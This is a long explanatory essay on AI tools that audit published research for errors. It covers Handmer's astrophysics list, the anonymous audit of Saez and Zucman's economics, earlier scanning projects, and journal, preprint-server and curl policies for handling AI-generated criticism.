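Momentum is mass times velocity, and it has a direction. When a star that isn't moving explodes, it pushes gas outwards on all sides, and the total momentum stays zero because pushes in opposite directions cancel. A simulation of a whole galaxy divides its gas into pieces that are often too large to show the explosion itself, so the program has to calculate how hard the explosion pushes each neighbouring piece.

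Hot gas inside the explosion keeps pushing as the blast sweeps up more material, so the outward push on each side grows. This happens on too small a scale for the program to simulate directly, so programmers also have to add the growth as a boost, the "sub-grid boost" in Claude's objection. The pushes in all directions should still add up to zero.

In an invented case with only two neighbours, an explosion pushes one to the left and the other to the right with ten units of momentum each, so the pushes cancel. If the program multiplies both by seven, they become 70 and 70 and still cancel. But if it calculates a separate boost for each neighbour, perhaps because the gas on one side is denser, it might multiply the left push by eight and the right push by six. The pushes are then 80 and 60, and the gas gains a net 20 units of momentum to the left when it should gain none.

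The objection's logic is therefore sound, but it doesn't prove the paper wrong. Hopkins and colleagues might have claimed exact conservation only for the material thrown out by the star, before the boost. "Exact" would then be correct for that step but loose as a description of the whole method. If they also claimed it for the boosted push, someone would have to check whether the method compensates for the difference elsewhere.

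The size of the imbalance matters too. The paper presented a method for distributing an explosion's momentum to the surrounding gas. The authors compared it with other methods and reported that some common ones were wrong by orders of magnitude when the simulation was too coarse. An imbalance of a few percent, pointing in a different direction for each explosion, would hardly affect that comparison, although the authors might need to describe their method more carefully. A large imbalance that always pointed the same way could push gas around a galaxy and would deserve a correction. A critic could measure the imbalance by running the method on a single explosion in uneven gas and adding up the momentum. That result would be far more useful to the authors than a sentence saying that conservation fails.

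### How far the expert checks go

Torrey's checks are good evidence that at least one claim, the first on the list, shouldn't be there. That is a bad sign for the rest if Handmer put his most convincing findings at the top, but it means less if he ordered them some other way.

The checks can't show what share of the 872 claimed errors are real, because Torrey picked papers he was familiar with and looked at only a few claims. Hopkins is an author of both papers discussed here, and both are about simulations. Claude may have done better or worse on papers about telescope data, where the mistakes could be simple errors in a table. A handful of checks isn't enough to support Durrett's statement that "a lot" of the 872 are AI errors, though it may well be right.

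A random sample would settle this fairly cheaply. If specialists checked 50 of the 872 claims and found 30 correct, the estimated precision would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The full list would then contain about 400 to 630 real errors. If two specialists each spent an hour on every sampled claim, the check would take 100 hours. Handmer could have paid for this before publishing and reported the result with the total.

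At an hour per claim, checking all 872 claims would take one person more than five months of full-time work. Durrett complained that the project had ended up using human time to fix the AI's errors, when it was meant to do the opposite. He and Torrey took on some of the checking, and other astronomers whose papers are on the list have to decide whether to do the same.

There is still a good case for what Handmer attempted, and Durrett calls the goal of using AI to fix the literature "great". A mistake in a highly cited paper can spread into hundreds of others, so it makes sense to start with the most-cited papers. Handmer also published each claim separately and named the paper, which let Torrey answer them one by one. The website disclosed that the screen of 50,269 papers had found little.

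The list could be valuable even if most of it is wrong. At a precision of only 10%, it would contain about 87 real major errors in influential papers, and if each check took an hour, finding each real error would take about ten hours. Many astronomers would consider that a good use of time. But the other 785 claims would be false accusations against named papers on a public website, and they would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

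### Two earlier scans

Two projects had run into the same problem almost two years earlier. One of them, the Black Spatula Project, began in late 2024, after the scare about black plastic kitchen utensils. The mistake behind the scare was that a paper gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. Anyone could confirm the error without knowing chemistry, which made it an unusually favourable example of what AI could find.

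Steve Newman, a software engineer, founded the project, and volunteers built its tools. By March 2025 they had analysed around 500 papers, according to the USAf news article that also recounts the utensils story. They contacted the authors privately instead of publishing the errors. Although the reported false-alarm rate was only around ten percent, Newman said the main bottleneck was finding experts to check the results.

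YesNoError was inspired by the Black Spatula Project but worked on a much larger scale, analysing more than 37,000 papers in two months. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, funded it with its own cryptocurrency. Its website flagged the papers in which the AI had found problems, but many of the flags had not been verified by a human.

The two available estimates of its accuracy differ widely. Schlicht's team contacted authors about roughly 100 mathematical errors from the first 10,000 papers. About 90% of the authors replied, and Schlicht said all but one agreed with the AI. Nick Brown, who studies scientific integrity at Linnaeus University in Sweden, looked at 40 papers flagged on the website and found 14 false positives. In some, the AI had reported that a figure was missing when it was there.

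Both results could be correct, because Schlicht's figure covers mathematical errors, which are among the easiest to confirm, while Brown looked at what a visitor to the website would see. He thought most of the reported problems were about writing, and he expected the project to create a huge amount of work with no obvious benefit. Michèle Nuijten, who had been through the statcheck dispute, warned that publicly accusing people of mistakes they had not made could damage their reputations.

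YesNoError planned to have PhD scientists verify its findings through ResearchHub, a platform that pays reviewers in cryptocurrency, but the checks had not started by March 2025.

### A more cautious public audit

A public audit can also make more modest claims. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a website of AI reviews of biology and medicine papers, describes its scores out of ten as an automated screen and not a judgement of misconduct. Its creators removed each paper's title, authors and journal before the model read it. They omit authors' names from the table for randomly sampled papers, although anyone who identifies a paper can look them up.

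According to the site, the model saw only the main text, so it may have criticised a paper for omitting material that was in a supplementary file. Authors can submit the missing material and ask for a decision on the score. The creators also ran the system on 164 papers from one of their own careers and published the results under that author's name.

They report a calibration test on 200 papers that the system had not been tuned on, in which no sound paper scored below five. Handmer's announcement gave no such figure. The test doesn't rule out a small false-alarm rate. If half of the 200 papers were sound, a system with a 1% false-alarm rate would still have produced no false alarms more than a third of the time. At that rate, a screen of 50,000 sound papers would wrongly fail 500.

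## The anonymous AI audit of Saez and Zucman's economics

Casey Handmer put his name to the list of astrophysics errors, so Durrett and Torrey knew whom they were answering. Three weeks earlier, an anonymous author had published a similar list about the economists Saez and Zucman. On 28 October 2026, six days before the US midterm elections, the economist Tyler Cowen promoted it in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (2026), a short post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Elon Musk then spread the post on X.

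Saez and Zucman, both at the University of California, Berkeley, are known for estimating the income and wealth of the richest people, and Zucman campaigns for minimum taxes on very large fortunes. That autumn, California was debating a 5% tax on billionaires. Atlantico's *La Californie essaye de mettre en oeuvre sa version de la taxe* (2026) reports a study that put the revenue at $30 billion instead of $100 billion. Critics were already disputing Zucman's own figures. Two days before Cowen's post, Atlantico's *Quand des données contradictoires ébranlent la preuve d’un impôt sur les milliardaires* (2026) set out the economic historian Phil Magness's objections to his figures for billionaires' tax rates.

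### How the audit worked

The audit is a website, also called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. It covers 138 papers that one or both of them wrote, many with other economists. Its author describes this procedure:

1. Two AI agents examined each paper separately, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.
2. Each agent obtained the paper and its replication data, the files that authors publish so that others can rerun their analysis. It recomputed the main numbers from these files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics.
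3. A third agent tried to refute every problem the first two had reported and dropped those that did not survive. It also looked for problems that both had missed.
4. The third agent graded what remained. A major problem materially changes a core number, a moderate one affects secondary results or changes a core result modestly, and a minor one is a slip in presentation or arithmetic.

This design is more careful than having a single model read a PDF. But any problem the third agent added went through fewer checks than the others. The headline figures also don't include how many problems the first two agents both found or how many the third one dropped. Those counts would help a reader judge how reliable the process was.

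The agents reported 2,035 problems, of which 147 were major. According to the website, "69% of papers have at least one". EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) takes this to mean at least one problem of any kind, but it more likely means at least one major problem. The first five papers on the site have between 11 and 22 problems each, and the average is almost 15 per paper, so it seems unlikely that the remaining 43 papers have none. If the figure refers to major problems, about 95 papers contain one.

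### The alleged errors

The claims differ greatly in how easily a reader can check them.

| Paper | Alleged problem | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% minimum tax on very rich UK households | The revenue estimate uses a lower existing tax rate than the study it cites | Reading the cited study |
| Offshore wealth and financial transparency | Nobody tested whether the change after 2013 was larger than chance | Running the test |
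| Real-time estimates of US inequality | Estimates published during the pandemic missed a rise that later tax data revealed | Comparing the old estimates with the tax data |
| Swedish holding companies | The comparison with the US uses a narrower legal definition there | Recalculating the US figure |
| How to assign US taxes to people | The paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders | Further research on who bears the tax |

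The UK paper, by Ben Tippet and Zucman, proposes a tax on households worth more than £100 million. It would top up their income tax to 2% of their wealth. According to the audit, Tippet and Zucman assume that these households now pay 0.2% of their wealth, while the study they cite uses 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. For a household with £200 million, the higher figure cuts the top-up from £3.6 million to £1.6 million. EconoTimes reports that the estimated revenue for the whole country falls from £10.41 billion to £8.01 billion, a drop of 23%.

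If the audit describes the cited study correctly, its criticism is useful. The tax would still raise about £8 billion, but a government planning its budget would want to know about the missing £2.4 billion. The audit's entry records no response from the authors to this calculation.

According to the audit, the offshore-wealth paper compares the link between getting rich and sending money to tax havens before and after 2013 without testing the difference between the two periods. The audit adds that, based on the paper's own numbers, chance could explain the change, though the pattern points the same way in every version of the analysis. The preprint experiment also lacked a test of the difference when it compared groups of authors.

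The corporate tax criticism is weaker. Government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of the tax, for example through lower wages. Under the agencies' rules, the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950 instead of 13, according to the audit. But the audit also criticizes the paper for saying that the agencies' method would show a fall of only 7 points. So Saez and Zucman had already told readers that the choice of assumption matters, and their estimate of its effect was larger than the audit's. The remaining dispute is about the size of the effect and which assumption is better.

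Checking all 2,035 problems would take about 320 hours at nine and a half minutes each, the average when 45 scientists graded AI reviews. Many would take far longer because checking them means going back to tax records. The 147 major problems alone would take one person about seven months at a working day each.

### What the author released

The website has a page for each paper with a full list of problems, but its account of the method does not link to the prompts, the agents' code or the recalculated data. Shreeharsh Kelkar, who works at Berkeley and calls Saez and Zucman colleagues, wrote in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (2026) on 16 November that the website's author had shared no data or code. Kelkar also links to an earlier version of the page, so the author had changed it at least once.

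As of mid-November, outsiders had the findings and a description of the method, but nothing they could rerun. Saez and Zucman had made more available than their critic, although according to the audit, its agents could not reproduce one paper's numbers from the public files.

### Cowen and Zucman

Cowen called the audit "extensive and thorough" and said economists needed a "radical revaluation" of Saez and Zucman's work and the policy arguments that rest on it. He also saw the audit as one step in AI's revision of economics, in which some researchers would gain status and others lose it. Four weeks earlier, in *Merging LLMs and economics research* (2026), he had shared a study of AI checks on thousands of economics papers.

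There is a reasonable case for publicising such an audit before an election, because the papers support proposals that politicians are debating now and a journal could take months to consider a criticism. But Cowen did not mention having checked any of the findings. He asked readers to reconsider two careers' worth of research based largely on totals that nobody had publicly verified.

Zucman answered the next day. According to Kelkar, he called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job and called Cowen a "merchant of doubt", a phrase associated with people who denied the harms of smoking. He brought up Cowen's connection to the investor Peter Thiel. He also replied that other economists had scrutinised the research for years and that its code and data were public.

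That is a fair reply to the suggestion that nobody had looked at the work before, but it doesn't answer any specific allegation. The defence of long scrutiny also doesn't apply to the UK paper, which appeared in July 2026 with a notice on its cover that it had not been peer reviewed. Cowen's connections may explain why he shared the audit, but they don't affect whether a cited study uses 0.2% or 1.2%. Zucman's complaint about the publicity is stronger, because Cowen's readers saw 2,035 alleged problems attributed to two named people before anybody had independently reviewed the claims.

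### A replication revolution or an endless argument

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, saw the dispute as the start of a "replication revolution". As he recounts in *THB at 6!* (2026), he left a tenured professorship for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes. By Kelkar's summary, Pielke argues that checking published research now takes far less time and money, especially when agents can work directly with a paper's data. Pielke had used Claude to repeat and update an analysis from a paper he published in 1999, and found that the work still needed an expert's judgement.

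Pielke also wants critics to accept the scrutiny they impose, so that "replications must also be replicable". The audit fails this test, and he considers that reason enough to ignore it. The rule makes sense for the totals, because nobody can check how the agents arrived at 2,035 or 147 without seeing their work. It seems too strict for the UK calculation, which a reader can check with the paper, the study it cites and a calculator. If the calculation is right, Tippet and Zucman should correct their estimate whether or not the auditor publishes code.

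Kelkar is less hopeful. He thinks AI checks could be very good for research if critics and authors cooperate, but he expects an "endless avalanche of papers and replications" if they use AI against each other. He thinks nobody gained from the dispute between Cowen and Zucman. That is a slight overstatement if even one of the checkable criticisms is right, but he has a point about how slowly such arguments end.

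One of the best-known disputes in economics supports him. In 2001, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published an influential paper on how colonial institutions affect a country's wealth today. In 2012, David Albouy published a replication that challenged its data. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 experts whether the original results still held. The experts disagreed, though they leaned slightly towards Albouy. Years of human argument had not settled the dispute over one paper, so a website covering 138 papers is unlikely to settle anything quickly.

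The cooperative use that Kelkar hopes for already exists. Several of the top five economics journals were trying out Refine, an AI tool that looks for errors in papers, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, said it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. An author who gets such a report from an editor can fix the paper before anyone uses its errors in a political argument.

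### How well AI reproduces social science

In the largest direct comparison of people and AI at this work, held in 2024, organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers in 103 teams to reproduce published social science results without AI, with its help, or by giving an AI only minimal guidance. The human-only and AI-assisted teams succeeded about equally often, and their success rates were more than 50 percentage points higher than that of the AI-led teams. The human-only teams also found the most major errors. These results are already dated, because the AI was the ChatGPT of 2024, which could do far less on its own than the agents in the Saez and Zucman audit.

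AI does much better in newer tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI checkers caught in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models caught about 30% in early 2025 and 99% by July 2026, when each paper contained a single error. The lowest cost of catching half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. These detection rates don't measure false alarms, which matter more for judging the 2,035 problems the audit reported.

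*Read the Paper, Write the Code* describes a harder test of reproduction, in which AI agents had to recreate the results of 48 social science papers without seeing the original code. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within the published 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the original data. This standard can be loose. If a paper estimates that a tax reduced savings by 10%, with an interval from 4% to 16%, an agent's estimate of 5% would pass.

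Unclear descriptions of methods caused more of the failures than weak models did. An agent may have to guess, for example, whether the authors dropped households with no income. If it guesses wrong, it can get a different number even when the published estimate is correct. The agents in the Saez and Zucman audit had an easier task when they could use the authors' files.

AI checks also find some discrepancy in most economics papers. In the study that Cowen shared at the start of October, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the data and code of 4,452 papers from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. Unlike the anonymous auditor, the three researchers released their workflow,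 so others can find out how many of these discrepancies matter.

### Comparing the totals

Cowen later shared a possible comparison group for the audit. *The Economist* and Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. According to a passage quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), AI models checked the papers and a person briefly looked for serious errors.

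| | Saez and Zucman audit | Random papers from top journals |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 138 | 100 |
| Problems reported | 2,035 | 4,158 |
| Average per paper | 15 | 42 |
| Papers with a serious error | 69% | 10% |

Saez and Zucman look almost three times as careful as their colleagues by the average number of problems, but seven times worse by serious errors. Neither comparison is fair, because the two projects used different tools and different definitions of a serious error, and the audit included working papers. The person who looked for serious errors may also have removed false alarms that the audit's third agent would have kept. A fair comparison would require running the same agents with the same instructions on both sets of papers.

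### Finding the method that fails

A motivated critic can fault most economic research without inventing an error, because the research involves choices that reasonable people make differently. A researcher who measures inequality has to decide whether to count income before or after government benefits, whether to compare individuals or households, who bears corporate tax, how to treat income that people hide from the tax office, and which year to start from. With just two defensible options for each, there are 32 ways to do the analysis.

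Suppose the paper's conclusion is true, but each version of the analysis has a 5% chance of missing it. If the versions were independent, a critic who tried all 32 would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one where the conclusion fails. The real chance is lower because all the versions use the same data, but the critic still has many more opportunities to find a failure than someone who runs a single check. A critic who publishes only the failure hasn't said anything false, but readers would judge it very differently if they knew that the other 31 versions supported the paper.

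Authors can do the same in reverse and publish only the version that suits them, so critics can legitimately try other methods. AI reduces the work this takes. Jessica Hullman, whose trial of Claude Code came up earlier, expects that a large replication project that used to take years could become one graduate student's summer project. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that coding agents make it easier to hide how many methods a researcher has tried. It recommends logging every attempt and testing the chosen method on data set aside in advance. There is no evidence that the anonymous auditor searched for methods that would make Saez and Zucman's results fail, but without logs nobody can rule it out.

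AI agents also make different choices without any motive. In another experiment, 150 agents given the same stock-market data and hypotheses reached different estimates. They often disagreed about what to measure. To test whether trading had grown, for example, one agent might count the shares traded and another their dollar value. If a fund's price doubles while the number of its shares traded falls by a quarter, trading has fallen by 25% on the first measure and risen by 50% on the second. Someone who wanted either answer could run several agents and keep a result that supported it.

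The audit's most politically charged finding is that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. The website's table shows 703 that overstate it and 19 that understate it. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, so the imbalance could mean that Saez and Zucman lean towards results they like.

Another possible explanation is that the third agent graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's headline claim. If a paper argues that inequality is rising and a mistake makes the rise look too small, correcting the mistake strengthens the claim. The agent could therefore have graded such a mistake as minor, which would have kept it out of the 97%.

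Overstating a paper's claim is also different from overstating inequality. The audit mainly criticizes the real-time estimates for showing inequality barely changing during the pandemic, when the top 1% had gained and the bottom half had lost ground. The paper may have overstated how accurate its method was, but this error led it to understate the rise in inequality.

The anonymous author audited only Saez and Zucman, but the same agents could audit economists who argue that wealth taxes raise little money. If 97% of the problems in those papers also overstated the authors' claims, the figure would be better evidence about the agents, or about how academics write, than about Saez and Zucman. Zucman continues to take public positions, most recently calling for more democratic governance of AI companies, as Boursorama's *Démocratiser l'IA, taxer les ultra-riches* (2026) reports. Both his opponents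 and his supporters have a reason to pay for audits of the other side's work.

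## Rules and tools that could limit nuisance without blocking criticism

The auditor of Saez and Zucman broke no known rule by withholding a name, code and recalculated data. Journals and preprint servers have recently written many rules about AI, most of which apply to papers. Some also cover letters and comments, but these rules can't stop a stranger from sending an email or putting up a website. Any measure against nuisance therefore works only in certain places, and most measures also burden some honest critics.

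### Checking first and showing the evidence

A sender can prevent most of the nuisance by checking each criticism before passing it on. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that every publication system relies on authors to check their own work before reviewers take a second look. When AI produces more than its user can review, nobody does that first check, and extra reviewers can't replace it. They are discussing research papers, but someone who forwards a model's criticisms unread has skipped the same check.

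Requiring senders to be certain would silence people with useful criticisms. A nurse may notice that the patient numbers in a trial don't add up without knowing whether the error changes the conclusion. A fairer rule would require senders to check only what any careful reader can, namely that the paper contains the passage they criticize, that the cited source supports the claim, and that the calculation gives the stated result. These checks would have stopped the letter about the malaria trial and would also catch false claims that a paper omits something. They would miss most criticisms that ignore a field's normal practices, because a sender from outside the field wouldn't know those practices.

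Editors could require critiques to include evidence, since they can't see whether a sender checked anything. PubPeer already tells commenters to demonstrate a conclusion instead of just stating it. For example, someone who thinks a number is impossible should provide a calculation, and someone who suspects that an author flipped or rotated part of an image should do the same to the original and post the result. An AI agent can do much of this easily, so the requirement adds little work for a careful sender and gives the author something specific to check.

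In Maier's example of a formal comment, the algebra is correct but irrelevant because it rests on a wrong guess about the data. Critics should therefore also have to list any assumptions that the paper doesn't state. Other critics can't publish what they know. A technician who saw a colleague throw away inconvenient measurements has no public document to cite, and PubPeer admits that it is not particularly suitable for such whistleblowers. Pielke's demand that replications be replicable would also exclude someone who worked with confidential medical records.

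### Named and anonymous critics

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, requires a named person to take responsibility for each submission. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) allows critiques and comments on other people's work, but the submitting author normally needs a public ORCID profile with the same name as on the paper. The server bans pseudonymous articles, although it makes allowances for people who have changed their names. The anonymous auditor therefore could not have posted the economics audit there.

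Requiring names does little to stop letter mills, because their authors want their names on the letters. The man with 137 letters in 2026 signed all of them. Names do help editors look up a sender's record, which is how the *PRiMER* editors found nearly 100 earlier letters. The requirement would have more effect on public audits and complaints, whose senders may not want publication credit.

It would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A doctoral student who finds duplicated images in a famous professor's papers may later need that professor's approval for a grant or a job. PubPeer promises never to willingly reveal information that could identify a commenter, and it has gone to court to defend commenters' anonymity.

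PubPeer's record suggests that its comments often identify real problems. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that of the 59,843 retractions since PubPeer opened in 2012, 20,784 (about 35%) were of papers that already had comments on the site. The median gap between the first comment and the retraction was ten months. These figures don't show how many comments were anonymous or how many led to the retraction. Some of the comments may have been automated statcheck reports, since Hartgerink posted more than 50,000 of them and the site has only just passed half a million comments.

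Researchers also contacted nearly 100,000 authors to ask what they think of PubPeer, including over 10,000 whose own papers had comments. Fewer than 1% responded, which is too few to show much about how most authors feel about anonymous criticism.

Opponents of anonymity argue that it protects careless or malicious critics as well as vulnerable ones. A named critic who makes 20 false accusations gets a reputation for it, but 20 anonymous comments can look like the work of 20 people, and PubPeer cannot identify anonymous commenters. The journal editor Dan Bolnick, quoted in *A cloud hangs over the paper in question*, makes a different objection, that PubPeer bypasses the journal and the outside experts its editor would choose.

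Named authors can be careless too. In November 2025, a paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* criticised PubPeer as open to "misuse". According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025), the paper credited Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder, with an article he never wrote.

PubPeer's pseudonymous accounts are a partial compromise. The site gives each account a random name from the tree of life, so critics can build a record without revealing who they are. Moderators check every comment from a new account before it appears. They can let trusted accounts post directly, and can return an account to moderation if it breaks the rules. A bulk sender could keep opening new accounts, but would have to wait for moderation each time.

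PubPeer also lets anyone post a claim that readers can verify from public information, but requires a signed account for claims based on personal knowledge. This rule seems sensible for AI critiques too. Readers can judge a counterexample to a theorem without knowing who found it, but when nobody has time to check a list of 2,000 alleged errors, its credibility depends heavily on trust in the person who compiled it.

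### Disclosure and critics who use AI for language

In August 2026, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, announced stricter rules on AI. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors may no longer use AI to draft letters to the editor, opinion pieces or online comments. They may use it to check grammar and spelling without disclosing it, and to translate if they do disclose it. A disclosure must name the software, version and manufacturer, give the dates of use and describe how the software was used. NISO (2026), an American standards organisation for publishing and libraries, stresses that under the guidance authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether AI or a person wrote it.

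If senders obey it, the ban would stop letters whose points and wording both come from a model. It could also catch some critics who use AI only for language. Suppose a doctor in Peru finds a real error in a trial. If she writes a letter in Spanish and has a model translate it, she appears to comply as long as she discloses the translation. If she gives the model her notes and asks for a letter in English, AI has drafted the letter, even though every point is hers.

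A detector may give both of her letters a high score, as detectors did with a human draft that ChatGPT had thoroughly reworked. Detectors would probably also flag letters from some countries more often than others. By Monnerat's figures, signs of AI writing are about twice as common in biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. If letters follow the same pattern, an editor who investigates every flag will investigate letters from those countries about twice as often, even if their criticisms are just as good.

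Honest disclosure can also hurt the author. In *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026), Guanlin Li examined 15 policy documents from ten major publishers and AI conferences. The documents require authors to disclose AI use but rarely tell reviewers how to interpret the disclosure, so a reviewer who dislikes AI can hold it against the author. RheumNow notes that some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear biased treatment. A dishonest sender avoids that risk by ticking "no", as the *PRiMER* authors may have done.

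Some journals already exempt language help from their AI disclosure rules. *Neurosurgical Review*, for example, doesn't require authors to declare AI copy-editing. One author of the commentaries it retracted over undisclosed AI text told Retraction Watch that retraction should be for serious misconduct, such as fabricated data or plagiarism, and not for "procedural oversights". Part of his complaint is reasonable, because readers can't tell from a notice about undisclosed AI whether a commentary's criticism was right, which is what they most need to know.

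SocArXiv has a more practical rule for translations. It allows them if the author discloses the AI use, and its moderators may ask for the original. A critic who wrote in Portuguese can show the original draft more easily than disprove a detector score. Journals could also ask critics which parts of a letter came from AI and promise not to count language help against it. PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints, prohibits reviewers from hiding their use of generative AI, but such a rule depends on reviewers having little to fear from disclosure.

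The JAMA rules also prohibit AI-assisted replies to editors and reviewers. If a journal enforces the rules only against people who admit to using AI, a careless critic can generate a letter in seconds while an honest author spends days answering it by hand.

### What happened to curl

The software project curl tried several of these measures against a flood of AI-generated security reports. Its free program transfers data over the internet, and many other programs rely on it. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. AI made it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that didn't exist, and the maintainers had to investigate each one.

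Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had. He then tried banning reporters, but a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

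According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A complete ban on AI would have left those flaws for someone else to find. Instead, the project stopped paying for reports and kept threatening to ban and ridicule people who wasted its time.

A May 2026 update to the same post quoted Stenberg on Anthropic's offer to give open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. A project that runs such a model itself can generate only as many reports as it has time to check. It can also stop if the reports are poor, as an author can with a private AI review.

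The comparison with science has limits. A maintainer can often test a reported flaw by running the program, whereas checking a criticism of a medical trial may require old patient data. Curl could also end its own reward, but a journal can't stop a university from counting letters in promotion decisions, and an AI agent that asks $30 for a brief isn't working for publication credit. Ending the bounty also ended payment for honest researchers who might have spent days on a real flaw.

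### Credit, caps and screening at journals

The closest thing letter writers get to a bounty is another entry on their publication list. Indexes could separate letters from research more clearly, and hiring committees could count letters separately or read a few of them. These changes would remove much of the reason for sending pointless letters but wouldn't affect senders with political or commercial motives.

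Removing all credit would hurt trainees, for whom a good letter can be early proof of skill. Rewarding only letters that lead to a correction would be far too strict, since only two of the 58 critiques in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample led to one. A committee would learn more from reading a candidate's three best letters than from counting all of them, although reading takes longer.

Another option is to cap submissions. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART, 2026) introduced a cap in July 2026. Its submissions had risen from about 45 to 50 a month in autumn 2023 to 119 in April 2026, and its editors largely blame generative AI. From 2027, an author may submit no more than three manuscripts a year. An author who has had two rejected without outside review can't submit a third.

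The cap gives authors a reason to check their work, because a careless submission uses up one of a few chances. But each manuscript counts toward every listed author's limit. A professor with five doctoral students could be a coauthor on only three of their submissions to the journal in a year, and the other two students would have to leave the professor out or submit elsewhere. The editors acknowledge the cap's drawbacks and will review it in June 2027.

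The same cap on letters would barely have affected the man who published 137 of them across 108 journals, because at three per journal he could have submitted 324. To limit him, journals would have to share their counts, perhaps through ORCID, and agree on a total. That total would also restrict a statistician who writes many good letters about trials in different fields. Limiting only rejected letters would affect the statistician less, but it would miss many prolific newcomers because journals have been accepting their letters.

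Screening critiques before authors have to respond comes closest to solving the problem that *Nature*'s contact-first procedure creates for them. European Gynecology & Obstetrics' *Post-Publication Discussions Policy* appears to follow this order, since its sections on editorial assessment and peer review of letters come before the one on inviting authors to reply. It also has a section on limiting prolonged disputes.

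The main danger of screening is that an editor rejects a correct criticism. Editors often know less about a paper than its authors, and may not want to admit that their journal published a mistake. An editor who is unsure could ask the authors one factual question, such as how many patients were in the study, and request a full response only if the answer leaves a serious concern. Rejected critics should get a reason and a way to appeal. They can still publish elsewhere, so screening saves the authors time without letting the journal block all criticism.

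### Platform rules

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit papers containing AI output they clearly haven't checked. Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, gave invented references and leftover chatbot remarks as examples of "incontrovertible evidence", as 404 Media reported. Moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a penalty, and authors can appeal before a suspension becomes final, according to TechSpot.

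According to CERN Courier (2026), authors can request reinstatement after a year, but in some cases arXiv will require work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. After three such submissions, arXiv typically imposes no further restriction. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says the growing number of suspect submissions is a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators.

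This rule could stop the sloppiest AI critiques posted as preprints, but a more careful sender could pass by deleting the chatbot's remarks and confirming that the references exist. The malaria letter would probably have passed a reference check, since the two papers it misrepresented were real. Sigurðsson warns that detection tools also become outdated quickly as AI changes and users adapt. The most obvious doubt about the policy is whether it can be enforced, as reflected in the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

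The suspension could punish honest people, because arXiv typically holds all coauthors responsible if they agreed to be listed. A student could be suspended for a year because a colleague pasted in an invented reference. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv would instead ask the group to identify and discipline the person responsible. A similar exception for junior coauthors who can show they had no part in the mistake would make the penalty fairer.

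A short, correct criticism of somebody else's paper might also struggle to meet a preprint server's demand for original research. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn (2026) objected after arXiv rejected a submission for lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". Hahn points to evidence that publication decisions are poor indicators of quality, and to the alternative of letting authors share work and leaving the field to scrutinise it.

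SocArXiv explicitly accepts critiques, but for about three months from November 2025 it turned away most papers about AI to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. Philip Cohen, its director, says people will make the decisions, without deferring to automated systems or entering an arms race against them.

SocArXiv's resulting policy, from March 2026, permits AI for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and some analysis, provided authors disclose it. Authors may not submit AI-written text verbatim or content they haven't thoroughly reviewed. They must also confirm that cited sources exist and that the paper describes them accurately. An author who checked every step of an AI-written critique would still have to rewrite the text before submitting it.

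SocArXiv's moderators also treat many short sections, bullet points and numbered paragraphs as warning signs. Honest critics often write that way because a numbered list lets authors answer each error separately. The policy warns that AI companies may include its rules in training data, and that models could then produce submissions that follow them exactly. A sender using such a model could pass a formatting test more easily than a person who had never read the policy.

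The March 2026 version of PubPeer's guidelines has no rule that mentions AI, and its rules apply to a comment's content regardless of what produced it. Moderators usually reject the output of automatic image-analysis tools because, in their experience, commenters almost never interpret it correctly. They are also very likely to reject comments that ask for a different paper, and they want comments about a study's limitations to explain how those limitations affect its results. These last two rules would remove some of the most common padding in AI-written letters and reviews.

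PubPeer also discourages dramatic words such as "major", "fundamental" and "fatal", and it forbids allegations of misconduct. An auditor who wanted to post 872 "major errors" there would have to describe each one and explain its effect on the paper. These rules burden honest critics less than a ban on AI would, because anyone with a specific point and adequate evidence can satisfy them.

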